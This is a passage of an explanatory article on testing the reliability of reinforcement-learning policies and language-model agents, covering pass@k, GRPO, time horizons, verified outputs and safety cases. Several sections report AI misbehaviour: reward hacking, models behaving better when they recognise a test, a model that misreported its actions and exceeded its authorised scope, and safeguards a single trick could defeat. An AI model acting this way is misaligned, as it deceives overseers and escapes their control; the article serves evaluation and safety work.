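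The owner can also collect more data. If the test used runs of the candidate, more runs will help a candidate that is good enough but unproven, provided the owner divides δ between the tests or uses a sequential test. If the test used records of the baseline, more records won't cover actions that the baseline never takes. Until better data are available, Steier advises estimating an interval for the new policy's performance instead of deploying the policy.

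A policy that fails its test can still be useful if it is released for a narrower set of conditions. Suppose a delivery robot succeeds 97% of the time in dry weather and 85% in rain, and 70% of days are dry. Its overall success rate is 93.4%, which misses a requirement of 95%. The owner could use the robot only on dry days and send a driver when it rains. The owner must be able to recognise the condition before a run starts. If the owner chose the condition after seeing which runs failed, they must also test the dry-weather success rate on new runs.

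The remaining choice is to lower the requirement openly. If the test gave a lower bound of 0.91, the owner can describe the robot as at least 91% reliable, and customers can decide whether that is enough. This needs no new data, because the bound is valid regardless of the requirement. But lowering the confidence level after a failure weakens the guarantee. An owner who tests at 95% confidence and settles for 90% if the policy fails is using a procedure with 90% confidence, even for policies that pass at 95%.

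### Does the test reject too much?

There is good evidence that these methods mostly return nothing, which is a problem for anyone who needs a working policy. Thomas and colleagues tested an algorithm that predicts job applicants' ability without systematically favouring either of two groups. With Hoeffding's inequality, it needed records of about 500,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time. In Laroche and colleagues' experiments, two competing methods never produced a policy that passed their own safety tests, so the published results for those methods describe policies that the tests would have blocked. High-confidence policy improvement performed best in those experiments with δ = 0.9, which is a confidence level of only 10%.

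Much of this caution comes from the bounds rather than from testing itself. With a t-test, the job-applicant algorithm needed only about 1,500 records, and its error rate still stayed below the permitted 5%. The owner may need even fewer records if the candidate policy can run before its release, for example in a simulator or on a closed site, because they can then count its successes directly instead of weighting records from another policy.

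The diabetes experiment is the fairest comparison, because both algorithms used the same data. The unrestricted algorithm became safe in about 95% of trials after roughly 75 days, so waiting for the cautious one added between one and two and a half months. That delay seems reasonable, because a doctor with a single patient couldn't have known whether 75 days had been enough. The objection to waiting is much stronger if there is no acceptable baseline and somebody has to act anyway.

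A policy that is only slightly better than required will often fail even a well-designed test. In the earlier 600-run test for p = 0.9, a policy that succeeds 92% of the time passes about half the time. Raising its chance of passing to 98% would take roughly 2,800 runs. An owner can do this calculation before collecting any data, then decide whether to run a longer test or train the policy to exceed the requirement by more.

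## Reliability of language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language model is also a policy: it chooses the next piece of text from the text so far, and a rollout is one complete answer. A language-model agent can also act, because some of the text it produces is commands to tools such as a web browser. Users can ask it for almost anything in ordinary language and rarely have a model of the environment, so most evidence about its reliability comes from trial runs.

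### Rewards that a program can check

Developers often train these models on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, for example by comparing the final number in a mathematics problem with the known answer or by running tests on code. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines the check for an agent as a function that compares the state of the environment before and after a run and outputs 1 or 0. With this reward, as with Wen's robot hand, the average reward is the success probability, here averaged over the training tasks.

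A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm scores each answer by

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the answers with positive scores more likely. If all eight are correct, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 99% of the time gets all eight right in 92% of groups of eight, so it learns nothing from most of its training on that problem, although it still fails 1% of the time.

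Passing a check shows only that the output met that check's criteria. A correct final number doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. A guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and when it is, the reward reinforces the bad reasoning behind it. An agent that repairs a program may pass every test but also delete a file that no test covers. Training reinforces any behaviour that passes, which is how reward hacking starts.

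### One success in k tries, or k successes

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two similar-looking measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

For an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a pass@3 of about 97% and a pass^3 of 34.3%.

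Both measures also depend on how success is spread over the tasks. The three agents in this table all succeed in 90% of runs:

| Success rates on individual tasks | At least one success in 8 | All 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 100% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 100% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

In the middle row, the average is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2, or 58%. The agent in the last row has the lowest pass@8 but may be the most useful, because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to someone else.

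The formulas assume that runs are independent, but *ReliabilityBench* warns that they often aren't. For example, if a website is down during a test, all the runs that need it fail together.

Estimating pass^k from a few runs is also harder than it looks. Given c successes in n runs, *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates it as

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. For eight successes in ten runs and k = 8, the result is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. The estimator is correct on average, but it varies enormously with so few runs. In repeated ten-run tests of an agent with a true rate of 80%, it would give 100% in 11% of tests and zero in 32%.

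*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* instead estimates pass^k as (c/n)ᵏ, where c is the number of successes in n runs. With eight successes in ten runs, this gives 16.8% for pass^8, which is the true value for an agent whose success probability p is 0.8. Over many ten-run tests of that agent, however, the estimate would average 29%. A cautious evaluator can calculate a lower bound on p and raise it to the power k. Eight successes in ten runs give a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound of 0.49 on p, so the lower bound on pass^8 is only about 0.35%.

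### What repeated runs have found

Coding agents solve far fewer tasks consistently than they solve at least once. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark with three trials per task, scores fell by a factor of two to three from pass@3 (at least one trial succeeds) to pass^3 (all three succeed). An agent that solves half the tasks at least once would therefore solve only 17–25% of the tasks in all three trials.

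*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks in three tiers, labelled go, divert and stop. A task counts towards pass^3 only if every decision is correct in all three attempts. On the divert tier, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best, GPT-5.6-luna, reached 0.111. The same failures kept recurring, so repeating the task wouldn't help much. On the stop tier, GPT-6-astra had the same score for pass^3 and pass@3, so it solved each task either every time or never. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on the stop tier and steadier on the go tier, while Claude-Sonnet-5 showed the opposite pattern, a difference that a single reliability score per agent would hide.

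Many published scores come from one run per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran each of 500 tasks ten times, criticises this practice. For example, the score of the agent in the middle row of the table would vary between runs of 500 tasks with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, and the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 1.8. A two-point gain after a developer changes the agent may therefore be due to chance.

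Comparing the same tasks before and after a change is more sensitive. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs or in none, and applies McNemar's test to the tasks that move into or out of the "every run" group. Suppose 12 tasks move in and three move out. If the change made no difference, each of these 15 tasks would be equally likely to move in or out, and the probability of 12 or more moving in would be only 1.8%.

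The label "solved in every run" is weak evidence of reliability when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time will pass three runs in a row 51% of the time.

Consistency differs from reliability, since an agent that always fails the same tasks is perfectly consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore compares the variation in outcomes with the largest variation possible at the agent's accuracy. It also measures whether the agent takes the same types of action in each run, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much the cost of successful runs varies. The paper treats the order of actions as an optional diagnostic, because a user who only needs the job done can ignore it.

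*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting such measures separately instead of combining them, and setting minimum acceptable results before any runs. Separate reporting is sensible for a bank because a good success rate shouldn't compensate for attempts at forbidden transactions.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, expresses ability as a time horizon. It measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which it succeeds 50% and 80% of the time.

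METR fits a curve on which success falls as tasks get longer. If h is the 50% horizon, the success probability on a task of length t is

1 / ( 1 + (t/h)^β ),

where β controls how steeply success falls. Setting this to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/β). Suppose two models both have a 50% horizon of 16 hours. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is four hours. If β is 0.5, it is one hour. For 99% reliability, the same curves give about ten minutes and six seconds. The 50% horizon is therefore a reasonable measure of progress but a poor guide for someone who needs a task done nearly every time. The 99% figures also rely on the shape of the curve far from most of the data, and only runs on short tasks could confirm them.

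How evaluators score cheating can change an estimate even more than the success level they choose. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending only on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

### Adding constraints to GRPO

A checker can test for unwanted behaviour as well as for success. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines GRPO with the Lagrangian multipliers described earlier. Each constraint limits the fraction of runs that may contain a violation, whereas the constraints in Roy and colleagues' video game limited the fraction of steps.

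The difficulty is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Girgis and colleagues show that combining the reward and the costs into one number and then standardising it changes their weights. The effective weight of each component is its multiplier times its own standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the combined score. If progress has a standard deviation of 0.4 within a group and collisions, which are rare, have one of 0.1, then with equal multipliers progress counts four times as much as collisions. Raising the collision multiplier also changes the shared denominator, which changes the influence of every other component.

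The new method standardises each component separately and then combines the results, so the multipliers keep their intended proportions. Girgis and colleagues first compared it with the obvious method in a grid world with lava and a battery that runs down, allowing violations 1% of the time. Training was more stable with the new method over five seeds, and its violation rates rose towards the limit, while the obvious method kept both rates near zero. Girgis and colleagues consider the near-zero rates a drawback because they leave the allowance for violations unused, but a user who cares mainly about reliability might prefer the obvious method.

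The driving experiments are more convincing. The policy was a three-billion-parameter vision-language model, which each method trained further after supervised training on driving data. The constrained methods aimed for 99% compliance with each of three rules: cause no collisions, stay within the drivable area and drive in the right direction. The table shows compliance with two of these rules on the real test scenes, as well as progress along the route and the benchmark's combined score.

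| Method | No at-fault collision | Within drivable area | Progress | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| GRPO on the combined score | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

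The new method has the best combined score, mostly because the car stays on the road more often. It hardly reduces collisions, and it misses all three targets, the third narrowly at 0.989. On synthetic scenes that require the car to correct its course, collision compliance falls to 0.853 and drivable-area compliance to 0.830. PPO with multipliers does better on these scenes in collisions and combined score.

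Training with GRPO on the combined score gave worse results than no reinforcement learning. The score drops to zero after any serious violation, so it is closer to what the user wants, but it gives the model little to learn from when violations are common.

Girgis and colleagues also trained language models on school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, while the constraints required correct answers in the right format. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the new method answered 88.7% of the problems correctly, using 257 tokens (pieces of text) on average. The method that combines first used only 120 tokens, but just 73.1% of its answers were correct. PPO with multipliers was slightly more accurate, at 89.1%, but used 328 tokens.

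### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a robot that pours ice, a language model can sometimes tell that its success rate is being measured, because test tasks may look artificial or run on an unusual computer setup. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured success rate is too high, and more runs won't correct the figure. This is a form of distribution shift in which the difference between trial and use itself changes the policy's behaviour.

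The possible error is easy to bound if the evaluator knows how often recognition happens. Let r be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test and m the measured success rate. Suppose that in the other runs it behaves as it would in real use. Even if every recognised run succeeds, the success probability in use is at least

(m − r) / (1 − r).

If m is 0.95 and r is 0.05, this gives 0.947, only slightly below m. If m stays at 0.95 and r is 0.6, it gives 0.875. If m and r are both 0.99, it gives zero, because a model could pass every test it recognises and fail every real task.

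Measuring r is the hard part. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and an evaluator can count how often that reasoning mentions a test. But a model may recognise a test without writing it down, and training can make this worse if it penalises text that reveals what the model is doing. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI has recommended tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further work, and hiding the step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. A limit on r would make the bound above usable, provided that the count reflects how often the model actually recognises tests.

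### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, in that it didn't always report its actions truthfully to users. It also exceeded its authorised scope by continuing with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

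A checker that evaluates only the finished task would pass an agent that used an account it had no permission to touch, even if the agent then misreported how it did the job. Evaluators therefore need a record of the agent's actions that doesn't rely on the agent's own report, and they need to count a task as successful only if the agent stayed within its authority.

The decision left GPT-6 Astra available, much as the release tests keep the baseline when a candidate fails. But Jain described a decline relative to that baseline, not a measured success rate below a stated requirement, and a decline doesn't show how reliable GPT-6 Astra is. OpenAI hopes to train the same underlying model further and use it in later versions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as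 an example of a model that the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

### Checking each output instead of the policy

A user who can check every result doesn't need a reliable policy. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if each step follows from fixed rules. It can also check a proof that code meets a formal specification. The user then needs to trust the checker and the statement being proved, but how often the model writes incorrect proofs doesn't matter.

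Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is the right measure when a checker can identify a correct attempt. If a model proves a theorem in 10% of independent attempts, then 44 attempts include a valid proof with a probability of 99%, and the checker can find it. For an agent that sends payments, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is more relevant because a later success doesn't undo an earlier mistake. The agent's actions need to be checked before they take effect, and a shield does this.

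When the checker is imperfect, the reliability of the outputs it accepts also depends on the reliability of the policy. Suppose software tests accept all correct programs and 1% of wrong ones. If the model writes a correct program 90% of the time, about one accepted program in 900 is wrong. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, about half the accepted programs are wrong. Repeated attempts at hard problems are therefore riskier than they seem, because each wrong attempt is another chance for a false acceptance.

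Even a perfect checker can accept a wrong program if the specification is incomplete. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Checking one output also doesn't show whether the next attempt will succeed, so a user with a deadline still needs to know the success rate.

### Can advanced AI come with a quantitative guarantee?

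*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the world. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, or meets it with at least a given probability.

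The case for such guarantees is strongest when even one failure would be unacceptable. Confirming through testing that the risk of failure is at most one in a million takes millions of trials without a failure. Even that evidence could be misleading if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. A proof about the policy doesn't depend on whether the model can recognise a test.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic consider it "probably infeasible to mathematically guarantee the real-world safety of an AI system." The main difficulty is modeling the world. A power grid obeys known equations, but nobody has equations for how millions of people will respond to an AI system's advice. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something that matters, then even a proof that failure has a one-in-a-million probability within the model only limits the overall probability of failure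 to about 1%.

One reply is that the world model, like the model behind a shield, needn't be accurate as long as its errors overstate the danger. This reply is good for a machine with limited movements but much weaker for an agent that writes to people, because a model that allows for every possible reaction would rule out almost every message.

Another reply is to restrict the system to settings that engineers can model, for example by letting it design a controller for the grid but not operate accounts on the internet. This limits both what the guarantee covers and what the product can do. Engineers could also monitor whether events still fit the model and switch to a baseline policy when they don't, but this helps only if they can detect the mismatch before harm occurs. These replies make guarantees plausible for narrow uses of advanced AI, but they don't yet answer the objection for a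 general-purpose agent with internet access.

### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a broader argument that can include proofs, trial runs and expert judgement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Anthropic's researchers have sketched several for AI, and would ideally like one to end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

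OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that such arguments can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal followed several incidents during training and testing, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July.

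Under some of the guidelines, developers should review training tasks for loopholes and adjust graders to penalise models that exploit them, so that bad behaviour isn't rewarded. Others cover cases where this fails, and call for isolated computers, live monitoring and tamper-proof records of the agents' actions. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and each of several senior managers should be able to veto a run.

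The guidelines cover reinforcement-learning runs but not the later use of a model. Applying them before deployment seems particularly useful for agents with access to real tools, because an unfinished policy can do damage before anyone has measured its success rate. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI reports that it has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release.

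The hardest claim to support in a safety case is that several safeguards together are strong enough. A sandbox and a monitor that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but may still miss 10% if the same trick defeats both. thezvi welcomes the guidelines but worries about their reliance on listing risks, and doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. thezvi would also count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. This would give developers more evidence about how often a model attempts unauthorised actions, which they need to know if the safeguards might fail together.

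Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, raises the more basic difficulty of deciding what counts as part of the system. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and describing the conditions in which it will operate. If the boundary is too narrow, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if it is too wide, they have to answer for things they can't control. For a parcel robot, the boundary might contain the robot and its software, and the conditions might be dry roads on one site. The boundary is much less clear for an agent that can write programs, run them on other computers and ask other agents for help. Long doubts that the established methods can simply carry over to advanced AI until researchers have better answers to such questions.
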